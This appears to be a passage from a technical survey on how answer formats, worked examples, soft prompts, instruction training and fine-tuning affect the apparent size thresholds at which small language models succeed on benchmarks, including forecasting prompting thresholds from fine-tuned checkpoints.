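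A model that always links letters to answers correctly can score 100%, even if it gets the question wrong. A model that always chooses A scores 25%, because each answer appears next to A in 6 of the 24 orders. A model that chooses at random each time would score about 35% on average, because it would usually pick one answer more often than the others by chance.

On 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 and the smaller of two InstructGPT models scored close to 25%, so their choice of letter probably depended little on the answer next to it. The full-size GPT-3 did better, and the larger InstructGPT and Codex scored about twice as high as GPT-3. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on following instructions, and Codex by training it further on code, so symbol binding (linking each letter to its answer) depends on more than size.

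A model's ability to link letters to answers determines whether asking for a letter raises or lowers its accuracy. With five worked examples, GPT-3 got 41.4% on OpenBookQA when it had to give a letter and 57.4% with the best way of scoring the answer texts. Codex got 83.0% with letters and 65.6% with texts. If Robinson and colleagues had tested only letters, they would have overestimated the difference in knowledge between the two models.

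Newer models show large differences between the formats as well, but the better format depends on the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 decoders zero-shot on eight benchmarks. These are the average scores on four of them:

| Benchmark | Chance | Letters | Answer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 63.6 | 40.1 |
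| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 25 | 34.4 | 70.8 |

On HellaSwag, the models seem barely better than guessing when they have to answer with a letter, but they score 70.8% when the tester compares the probabilities of the four continuations. Comparing probabilities this way is almost the same as the models' pretraining task. MMLU questions often involve picking the true statement from several, so having all the options in the prompt helps. Worked examples narrowed the gap between the formats, but even ten often didn't close it.

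Lee and colleagues report averages over all their models, so these figures don't show whether the smaller ones had more trouble with letters. If a small model scores 25% on MMLU, a simple check is to reverse the order of the options and see whether it picks different letters. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) uses this check and also scores the answer texts.

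### Worked examples that don't help

Worked examples can show a model what form its answer should take, but small models don't always use the rest of the information in them. When the examples have swapped labels, such as "negative" for good reviews, small models tend to keep to the usual meanings, while larger ones can follow the swapped labels. Adding an example can also lower accuracy, as it did for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the 14 encyclopedia topics, where one example reduced accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues found that such drops happen because the model often repeats the example's label.

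Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, suggest that models may need about 8 billion parameters to use worked examples effectively. They tested seven models on software requirements, which are statements of what a program must do. The first task was to separate functional requirements, which describe what the software does, from non-functional ones such as speed and security. The second had about a dozen classes. These are F1 scores for six of the models, each with the number of examples that suited it best:

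| Model | Parameters | Two classes | About a dozen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 7B | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Not public | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The suggestion is based on the gap between the two Llama models and on Gemma's scores, which fell with too many examples. The table doesn't support a general threshold at 8 billion parameters, because Gemma is half that size and does as well as GPT-4o on both tasks. On a larger dataset, too many examples also lowered the scores of GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, while Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, kept improving with more examples.

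The smallest model's low score on the two-class task looks like label bias. It recognised 98% of the functional requirements but only 24% of the non-functional ones, so it must have labelled most requirements as functional. On the harder task it came within 0.05 of GPT-4o, which would be surprising if it were too small to learn from examples. Tang and colleagues didn't test whether correcting the bias would help.

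The AG News study doesn't show a simple relationship with size either. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
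| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |

The smallest Llama needs an example to do well, while the other two do best without any. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that eight examples made the prompt too long for the smallest model. That is unlikely, because the same model got its best results on software requirements with 10 to 20 examples.

The order of the examples is a more likely cause. Dwivedi and Soni always grouped them by class, so with eight examples and four classes, the last two presumably had the same label. Zhao and colleagues found that repeating a label at the end of the prompt biases a model towards that label. With one to three examples, at least one of the four labels is missing, which may also distort the predictions. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of examples for each count, so their curves don't separate the effect of the number of examples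 from that of their choice and order.

### One ability, two tests

All of these failures come from demands that have little to do with the ability the test is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands are harder on small models. The idea comes from developmental psychology, where a young child may fail a test because the question is confusing, even if the child has the ability in question. They compared an easier and a more demanding test of each of four abilities:

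| Ability | Easier test | More demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Write the answer |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | Write the answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Measure the word's probability directly after the passage | Measure its probability after a prompt that asks which word comes next |
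| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct, with "1" or "2" as the answer |

These tests covered 13 pretrained decoders that had not been fine-tuned, from five families: Pythia (1 to 12 billion parameters), OLMo (1 and 7 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

For three of the abilities, they measured the gap between the tests in log odds:

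gap = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ is accuracy on the easier test and *p*₂ is accuracy on the harder one. In an invented example, a small model that scores 80% on the easier test and 50% on the harder one has a gap of 1.39, and a large model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.81. For word prediction, the gap is the difference in the log-probability of the right word.

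The gap generally shrank as models grew. The trend was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the puzzles. In the Pythia family, the gap hardly changed with size. On the demanding grammar test, the Pythia and OLMo models scored close to 50% at every size, so the gap had not started to close even at 12 billion parameters. Hu and Frank suggest that Pythia's much smaller training set may explain the difference.

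More training had a similar effect to more parameters. Hu and Frank tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training. On both tasks, it improved earlier on the easier test.

The evidence is strongest for word prediction. Both versions of that test are scored in the same way, so guessing alone should not create a gap between them. The same is true of the grammar test, but its result is close to the usual cut-off of p = 0.05. Guessing can create a gap when a test compares listed answers with written ones. A model that guesses between two options gets 50%, but it may get 1% if it has to write the answer, which makes a gap of 4.6 in log-odds without any hidden ability. That gap would shrink as the model learned the task. Each demanding language test used only one prompt wording, so other wordings might give larger or smaller gaps.

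An easier test can also make a model look better than it is. On the puzzles, small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they preferred unrelated answers to both. Larger models strongly favored the tempting answer. A small model could therefore score well on an easier test that compares only the right and tempting answers, without solving the puzzle.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model must lack an ability if it fails a test of it. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis raise the same concern about memory tests, where a low score can mean that a model hasn't understood the instructions.

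### When small models don't collapse

Small models often classify well with a prompt. *Small Language Models are Good Too* (Lepagnol, Gerald and colleagues, 2024) tested 72 models on 15 datasets, using prompts without worked examples. The models were decoders and encoder-decoders like T5, with 77 million to 40 billion parameters. On 12 of the datasets, the correlation between size and score was not statistically significant, though it came close to significance on two of them. On the other three, larger models scored higher on one and lower on two. Size explained at most about 8% of the variation in scores on any dataset.

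On ten of the datasets, the best model had fewer than 4 billion parameters. A model with 783 million parameters scored 93.3% on IMDb film reviews and 97.7% on Yelp reviews, where guessing gives about 50%.

Several features of the study helped small models. Its scoring always picked one of the listed labels, so no model could fail by giving an invalid answer. Many of the models were also instruction-tuned. The best model on IMDb and Yelp was a version of Flan-T5, whose instruction training probably included both datasets. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that training models on the kind of task a test uses distorts comparisons between them and claims about emergence.

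Making a given model larger may still affect its accuracy, despite the weak correlations. The 72 models also differ in training data, architecture and instruction training, which can hide the effect of size. Accuracy can also be similar across sizes because large models do poorly, rather than because small ones do well. Lepagnol and colleagues used a single, unoptimised prompt for each dataset, and on some datasets no model did well. The best score for identifying married couples in a text, for example, was 0.521, compared with 0.479 for always giving the most common answer.

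Their results also cast some doubt on how much the scoring method matters. They compared several methods, including Holtzman and colleagues' correction, and found no significant difference overall. But they tested for an effect across all the datasets at once, so a correction could still matter a lot for a particular model and task.

Older models without instruction training can also do well on short, familiar texts. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests with four worked examples, GPT-2 with 760 million parameters got 85.9% on SST-2, and GPT-3 with 2.7 billion got 88.1%. The same GPT-3 model got only 59.1% when Zhao and colleagues tested it, also with four examples. The two groups used different examples and probably different prompts, which evidently affected accuracy more than the threefold difference in model size did.

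Small models sometimes fail because they haven't learned the task. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes a 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and other institutions, who trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on tasks that varied in how often they appeared in the data. In some cases, small models couldn't reliably learn the rare tasks, even after extremely long training. A better prompt probably wouldn't help with these tasks, but including them more often in the training data might.

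## Trained prompts and instruction training

Models with a few hundred million parameters can classify well with fixed weights if trained vectors replace the written prompt, so fixed weights alone don't cause a size threshold. Small models can also learn to use a written prompt if their weights are trained on a few dozen examples of the task or on other tasks.

Ordinary prompting and fine-tuning differ in several ways at once. The methods in between change only some of them:

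| Method | Model's weights | Prompt | Labelled examples of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Fixed | Text | None, or a few in the prompt |
| Soft prompts | Fixed | Trained vectors | Usually a full training set |
| Instruction training | Updated on other tasks | Text | None, or a few in the prompt |
| Pattern-based fine-tuning | Updated | Text | Often only a few dozen |
| Fine-tuning | Updated | None | Usually hundreds or more |

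### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors that enter a model's first layer together with the embeddings, which are the vectors for the tokens of the text. Unlike embeddings, the trained vectors don't have to correspond to any tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, write the probability of an answer *Y* as

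*P*θ(*Y* | [*P*; *X*])

Here *X* holds the embeddings of the text, *P* holds the trained vectors, [*P*; *X*] is *P* placed in front of *X*, and θ stands for the model's weights. Training uses labelled examples and the same loss as fine-tuning, *L* = −ln *P*θ(*Y* | [*P*; *X*]) for the right answer *Y*. In its simplest form, each update is

*P* ← *P* − η ∂*L*/∂*P*

where η is the learning rate. The gradient passes back through every layer, but only *P* changes. For the film review, the model would read 100 trained vectors followed by the review, and each update would make "positive" a little more probable as the output.

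Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts on SuperGLUE with five sizes of T5, from 77 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained a separate prompt for each task on its full training set. With these prompts, the smaller models scored well below their fine-tuned versions, but the gap narrowed with size and closed at 11 billion parameters. At that size, soft prompts also matched a stronger baseline that was fine-tuned on all the tasks together. A prompt for the largest model contains 409,600 trained numbers, or 0.004% of the model's parameters.

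The largest model was also less sensitive to how the prompt was trained. It did well with a single trained vector, while most of the smaller models needed more. Using more than 20 vectors brought only small gains at every model size. The vectors' starting values mattered a lot in small models, which did best when the vectors began as the embeddings of the class names. At 11 billion parameters, random starting values worked equally well.

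T5 with soft prompts did much better than GPT-3 with few-shot prompts. The smallest T5 matched the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, and T5-Large, with 783 million parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On WiC, where the largest GPT-3 scored close to chance, the largest T5 averaged 76.2%. But the soft prompts for WiC were trained on 5,428 labelled examples, while GPT-3 was given 32, and the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from replacing text prompts with trained vectors.

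In a smaller experiment, Lester and colleagues gave GPT-3's written prompts to their T5 models, which scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size. The same T5 models, with the same fixed weights, did well with trained vectors, so differences between models can't explain the improvement. Part of it must come from the labelled examples, which could have taught the vectors about the task as well as the form of the answer.

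### Prompts that never produce a valid label

T5 is hard to control with a prompt because of its original pretraining, which removes stretches of text, puts a special marker in each gap, and trains the model to write the missing pieces. Every output in pretraining therefore starts with a marker. Fine-tuning easily removes this tendency, but a soft prompt can't change the weights that produce it.

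For their main experiment, Lester and colleagues first trained T5 to continue ordinary text, for about a tenth as many steps as its pretraining. Without this extra training, the middle three of the five model sizes (248 million to 2.8 billion parameters) scored 0% on many tasks because they never learned to produce a valid class name. Instead, they copied parts of the input or produced nothing. The smallest model did better than these three, and the largest did well.

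The scores varied little across three training runs, so chance doesn't explain the failures. With the extra training, all five sizes worked reliably. A model can therefore score zero at one size and well at another because of what its pretraining taught it to output. Anyone who had tested only the four larger models would have seen what looked like a size threshold between 2.8 and 11 billion parameters.

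### Trained vectors at every layer

Small models with fixed weights can match fine-tuning if the trained vectors enter at every layer. In an ordinary soft prompt, the vectors enter once, and the fixed layers then transform them along with the text. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *P-Tuning v2*, give each layer its own trained vectors. This allows more trained parameters, and the vectors in later layers have a more direct effect on the prediction. Their results include these two SuperGLUE tasks, where the baselines are 62% for BoolQ and about 50% for COPA:

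| Model | Parameters | BoolQ, fine-tuned | BoolQ, input only | BoolQ, every layer | COPA, fine-tuned | COPA, input only | COPA, every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 335M | 77.7 | 67.2 | 75.8 | 69.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 86.9 | 62.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 63.0 | 93.0 |
| GLM | 2B | 88.3 | 79.7 | 87.0 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| GLM | 10B | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

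RoBERTa-large gets 84.8% on BoolQ with trained vectors at every layer and its own weights fixed. It scores no better than always answering yes when the vectors are only at the input, even though the model is large enough, at 355 million parameters, to do the task with fixed weights.

P-tuning v2 also replaces label words with a trained classification head, which could have caused some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues checked this by restoring the label words in RoBERTa-large. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on BoolQ and by at most 1.8 on three other tasks, so the head made little difference. All their models were bidirectional and trained on full training sets, so the results don't show how well the method works in small GPT-style models or with few labeled examples.

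### Too small, or badly trained?

Soft prompts can fail in a small model because of how they were trained. Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Delta Tuning*, compared several ways of training a small number of parameters on more than 100 tasks. These are some of their results for T5-Base (248 million parameters) and T5-Large (783 million):

| Task | Baseline | Base, soft prompt | Large, soft prompt | Base, vectors at every layer | Base, fine-tuned |
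|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50 | 92.2 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 94.3 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25 | 91.4 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 95.2 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 35 | 35.4 | 86.1 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| QNLI (question answered or not) | 50 | 52.3 | 93.0 | 87.5 | 92.6 |
| RTE (entailment) | 50 | 45.3 | 79.1 | 72.7 | 80.6 |

The three tasks that compare two texts seem to have a clear threshold between the two model sizes. The soft prompt does not help the smaller model on these tasks, but works well for it on film reviews and news topics. Brown and colleagues noticed a similar contrast in GPT-3's few-shot results.

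The threshold does not appear in another experiment in the same study, where soft prompts in T5-Base averaged 81.6% on MNLI, 87.8% on QNLI and 64.3% on RTE. The model was the same size in both experiments, so size can't have caused the chance-level scores on MNLI and QNLI. Ding and colleagues found that soft prompts learn more slowly in small models, so training in the first experiment may have stopped too early or become stuck.

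Differences between training methods also shrink as models grow. Su, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-efficient Tuning*, compared soft prompts, three other methods that train few parameters, and full fine-tuning. From the smallest to the largest model, the standard deviation of the five methods' average scores fell from 5.1 to 2.7 points in BERT, from 2.8 to 1.7 in T5, and from 3.5 to 2.5 in BLOOM, a family of decoders. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, since high scores have less room to differ.

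The number of trained parameters also has a threshold. Su and colleagues added varying numbers of trained parameters at random positions in a model. Accuracy stayed at chance below the threshold and quickly reached 80% to 90% of the fully fine-tuned score just above it. The threshold was between 400 and 1,600 parameters in their smallest BERT and between 800 and 3,200 in the largest, so a larger model didn't lower it. Larger models did need fewer trained parameters to match full fine-tuning.

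The minimum number of trained parameters probably depends on where they are. It was about 8,000 in the 11-billion-parameter T5, but Lester and colleagues got good results in a model of that size by training a single vector of only 4,096 numbers.

Training a soft prompt requires the model's gradients, which users of commercial models usually can't get. They can still use labelled examples to improve a written prompt, as Šuppa and Kopčan did with Jev.

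### Keeping the written prompt and updating the weights

Pattern-based fine-tuning keeps the template and label words of a written prompt, but trains the model's weights to make the right label word more probable. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, applied it to ALBERT, a BERT-style model with 223 million parameters, using 32 labelled examples per task. They trained models on several templates, used these models to label more text, and trained one final classifier on that text. The classifier averaged 74.0 on the SuperGLUE test set, compared with 71.8 for few-shot prompting of the largest GPT-3.

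GPT-3 has 785 times as many parameters as ALBERT but does about 70 times as much computation per token. ALBERT uses the same weights in all twelve of its layers, so it does about as much computation per token as a model without shared weights that has 2.4 billion parameters.

The method combines a written prompt with training, and Schick and Schütze also tested each part without the other:

| ALBERT, 223M | CB | RTE | MultiRC |
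|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompts, no training | 33.5 | 55.0 | 3.9 |
| Training with a new head, no prompts | 60.7 | 50.2 | 4.3 |
| Written prompts and training | 85.1 | 69.8 | 37.9 |

MultiRC is a reading test, scored here by the share of questions with every answer judged correctly. On RTE and MultiRC, neither part achieves much alone. A new classification head starts with random weights, and 32 examples are too few to train it. Label words let the model use its pretrained output layer, which the examples only need to adjust.

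The improvement didn't come from the extra unlabelled text, since on these three tasks the models trained on individual templates did slightly better as a group than the final classifier. The choice of labelled examples mattered more. On RTE, the group scored 66.4% with the original examples and 61.4% with each of two other random sets.

Another comparison changes how the model uses its labelled examples. The pretrained model XLNet scored 56.3% on CB and 49.5% on RTE with the 32 examples in its prompt, and 88.7% and 60.4% when it was trained on them instead. The trained version also had several templates and unlabelled text, but a large part of the gain probably came from updating the weights.

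Pattern-based fine-tuning doesn't remove every threshold. ALBERT still scored 50.7% on WiC. After training on 32 examples, GPT-2 (345 million parameters) scored 47.7% on RTE, while RoBERTa (355 million) scored 62.8%. GPT-2 processes text only from left to right, which may make it harder to compare two sentences, but the models' pretraining data also differed.

Keeping the prompt during fine-tuning helps less as the number of labelled examples grows. In *Performance-Efficiency Trade-Offs in Adapting Language Models to Text Classification Tasks*, Aina, Voskarides and Blanco (2022) tested BERT models with 11 to 336 million parameters on four datasets. Pattern-based fine-tuning, which keeps the prompt, nearly always beat standard fine-tuning with fewer than 320 labelled examples, but the difference gradually disappeared with more. Even the smallest model did well with few labelled examples if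 it was also trained on 10,000 texts labelled by the largest model.

In *LiST*, Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) kept RoBERTa-large's original layers fixed and trained 14 million parameters, mostly in small added layers. With 30 labelled examples per task and unlabelled text, this worked as well as training all 355 million parameters in the same way, and beat few-shot prompting of GPT-3 by 33%.

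### Instruction training

Instruction training updates a model's weights on many tasks written as instructions, so that it can follow prompts for tasks it hasn't trained on. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, trained a 137-billion-parameter decoder this way and called the result FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve groups by type of task and left the whole group they were testing out of the training data. The model they tested on entailment, for example, had not trained on entailment or paraphrase detection.

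Zero-shot FLAN beat few-shot GPT-3 by a large margin on RTE, ANLI and BoolQ. FLAN's prompts listed the permitted answers, which reduces the problem of synonyms. Instruction training was much less useful on tasks that only require continuing a text, such as COPA. FLAN beat the original model on only three of seven such tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun resolution.

When Wei and colleagues trained a model on the same datasets without instructions, accuracy on new tasks was much lower, so practice on many tasks can't explain the whole gain from instruction training. Soft prompts also worked better in FLAN than in the original model, often by more than 10% when trained on only 32 examples, so instruction training seems to do more than help a model understand written requests.

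Wei and colleagues tried the same training on five model sizes and found that it raised scores on new tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. They didn't test this explanation, and they cite other work in which similar training helped a model with 140 million parameters.

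Later results make a general threshold above 8 billion parameters very unlikely. Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, trained T5 on about 1,800 tasks to make Flan-T5. These are their few-shot scores on MMLU, where chance is 25%:

| Parameters | T5 | Flan-T5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80M | 26.7 | 28.7 | 2.0 |
| 250M | 25.7 | 35.9 | 10.2 |
| 780M | 25.1 | 45.1 | 20.0 |
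| 3B | 25.7 | 52.4 | 26.7 |
| 11B | 25.9 | 55.1 | 29.2 |

Before instruction training, T5 was at chance or barely above it at every size. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily with model size, starting from the 80-million-parameter model. The larger models must have learned much of the necessary knowledge in pretraining, because instruction training is unlikely to have taught them the answers to so many exam questions. The instruction training did include many other multiple-choice questions, so part of the gain probably came from learning to match answers to letters.

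It isn't clear why small models gained from this training but not from FLAN's. Flan-T5 was trained on far more tasks and processed its input in both directions. The tests also differed. T5 was already at chance on MMLU, so its score could hardly fall. The small models that Wei and colleagues tested could lose abilities they already had.

The effect of instruction training is harder to isolate in newer models. Developers often include instructions in the pretraining data, as Weller and colleagues did for Ettin in 2025, so a model without separate instruction training may already have seen thousands of prompts.

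In 2025, Clavié, Cooper and Warner combined instruction training with the masked label words of pattern-based fine-tuning. Their model, ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, is a BERT-style model with about 400 million parameters that answers instructions by filling in a masked token. With zero-shot prompts, it beats decoders of similar size on MMLU and reaches 93% of the score of a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters. The method worked much less well in encoders pretrained on less text from a narrower range of sources, so even after instruction training, a small model's low score may be due to its pretraining data rather than its size.

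## How fine-tuning moves the threshold to smaller models

On some tasks, fine-tuning lowers the size threshold without removing it. Fine-tuned models still stay near chance up to a certain scale, but they start to improve at a weaker model than prompted ones do. Adding labelled examples lowers the threshold further. This shift is regular enough that researchers can sometimes fine-tune small models to predict when larger ones will start to succeed with a prompt.

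Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, using OpenLLaMA decoders with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining, on four tasks: MMLU, CoLA, GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge). With few-shot prompts, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored close to chance on all four, while the two larger models rose above chance before the end of pretraining.

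### Why pretraining loss replaces model size

An early checkpoint has as many parameters as the finished model but is much worse at predicting text, so Snell and colleagues ranked checkpoints by pretraining loss instead of parameter count.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence for this choice in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained decoders with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and prompted checkpoints of each on twelve tasks in English and Chinese. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, the scores for all three sizes fell on the same curve. Those for another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and different amounts of training, mostly did too.

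On eight of the tasks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K and their two Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model size, and then rose. The threshold on MMLU also appeared when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with scores that give partial credit.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters roughly follows

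*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀ / *N*)^α

Here *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model was, and *N*₀ and α are fitted constants. If a task's threshold is at a loss of η, the smallest model that can reach it has

*N* = *N*₀ × (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. With invented values of 1 million for *N*₀, 0.1 for α, 1.7 for *L*∞ and 2.2 for η, this gives about 1 billion parameters. Training on more data lowers *L*∞. If it fell to 1.6, a model with 165 million parameters would be enough. The same task can therefore have very different size thresholds in two model families.

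Loss is a good measure of scale only among models pretrained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that such models have the same abilities at the same loss, even if their architectures and training settings differ. This doesn't hold across datasets, because some text is easier to predict and loss also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA, pretrained on different data, by measuring their loss on the same web text. The second version rose above chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.32, and the first only when its loss fell to 2.23.

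Pretraining loss also predicts fine-tuned scores less reliably. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares 1-billion-parameter models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. The model with the lowest pretraining loss (2.609) did noticeably worse after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks than models with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can lower scores after fine-tuning.

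### The threshold after fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint on the full training set for each task, and the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints also on smaller random samples. On most tasks, the fine-tuned scores stayed flat and then rose, as the prompted scores did. The point where the rise began, which they call the elbow, came at a higher loss with fine-tuning, meaning in weaker models. The shift was the same for all three model sizes at a given loss.

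They describe the pattern with a bent line:

Perf = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Perf is the score on the task and *L* is the model's pretraining loss. *E* is the loss at the elbow, *B* is the score before it, and *A* is the number of points gained for each unit of loss below *E*. If *L* is higher than *E*, the first term is zero, so the score is *B*.

The position of the elbow depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

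*E*(*D*) = *k* × log(*D*)^α + *C*

*C* is where the elbow would be with a single example, since log(1) is 0, and *k* and α determine how far additional examples move it. (This α is unrelated to the one in the formula for loss.)

In an invented example for a four-option test, *A* is 100, *B* is 25, *k* is 0.005, α is 2 and *C* is 1.80. With natural logarithms, 500 examples put the elbow at 0.005 × 6.21² + 1.80, or 1.99. A model with a loss of 1.9 then scores 100 × (1.99 − 1.9) + 25, or about 34%. The same calculation gives the other scores:

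| Pretraining loss | 5 examples (elbow at 1.81) | 500 examples (elbow at 1.99) | 5,000 examples (elbow at 2.16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2.1 | 25% | 25% | 31% |
| 1.9 | 25% | 34% | 51% |
| 1.7 | 36% | 54% | 71% |

Every column still shows a threshold above which accuracy rises sharply. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples raises the accuracy of the model whose loss is 2.1, but the weakest model stays at chance.

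This may explain why most of the fine-tuned encoders described earlier showed no threshold. With a large training set, the elbow can lie below the weakest model tested, as it did on CoLA, where fine-tuning on the full training set moved it below all the OpenLLaMA checkpoints. Much smaller models can still fall below the elbow, as the two smallest BERT models did in Google's CoLA results.

### Predicting when prompting will work

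Researchers can use the formula to estimate the elbow for prompting from models that haven't reached it. In the invented example, suppose the best available model has a loss of 1.9, so every model scores 25% when prompted. Their fine-tuned scores still show where the elbow is for 500 and 5,000 examples. Researchers can fit *k*, α and *C* to those scores and then calculate *E*(5), the elbow for a prompt with five worked examples. The result is a loss of 1.81, below which prompting should start to work.

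S-curve forecasts can't do this, because they need scores that have already started to rise.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, then used the larger models to find the true elbows. They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. All four were:

| Task | Predicted elbow | True elbow | Error | Furthest successful prediction |
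|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

The last column comes from repeating the fit with fewer checkpoints. On MMLU, the prediction still succeeded when the first model past the elbow was pretrained with 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit.

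A margin of 0.1 nats is fairly generous, as it equals the difference in loss between the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family. The full fits also extrapolated only a short distance. The best 3-billion-parameter checkpoint must have had a loss between 1.83 and 1.98, because three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were past the GSM8K elbow (though they still scored under 3%) and none was past the other three elbows. A guess that those three elbows lay just beyond the best checkpoint would have been wrong by at most 0.17 nats. The predictions made further ahead are therefore more impressive than the small errors in the table.

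Those predictions are less stable, however. On GSM8K, the fit that succeeded 3.9 times ahead used fewer checkpoints than one that narrowly failed with an error of 0.110. Without that success, the lead would be only about 1.3 times. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985.

The error also depended on the choice of fine-tuning examples. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of each size. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 1.557 using only one of them and 0.035 using only the other. The uncertainty estimates were also too narrow, since the true elbow was outside the 90% interval on CoLA and just outside it on MMLU.

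Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they couldn't check. With a prompt, LLaMA 2 solved at most 0.16% of the difficult programming problems in APPS, even at 70 billion parameters. By fine-tuning its 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, they estimated that the elbow for prompting was at a loss of 1.36, compared with the largest model's loss of 1.50. From the relationship between size and loss in the LLaMA 2 family, they estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach a loss of 1.36, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Another way of estimating the uncertainty gave 225 to 830 billion. Testing the forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data as LLaMA 2. Meta's later 405-billion-parameter model doesn't qualify because its training data was different and much larger.

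### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

The elbow may move because fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already has but doesn't show when prompted, or because it teaches the model something it would otherwise learn only with more pretraining. Snell and colleagues say they don't know which explanation is right.

The small size of the changes needed suggests that fine-tuning mostly reveals abilities. In an extra experiment on MMLU, Snell and colleagues used LoRA, a method that keeps each original weight matrix *W* fixed and trains a small addition to it. In the smallest version, called rank 1, the matrix becomes

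*W* + *uv*ᵀ

where *u* and *v* are trained vectors. For a matrix with 3,200 rows and 3,200 columns, this means training 6,400 numbers instead of 10.2 million. Rank-1 LoRA moved the elbow about as far as updating all the weights did.

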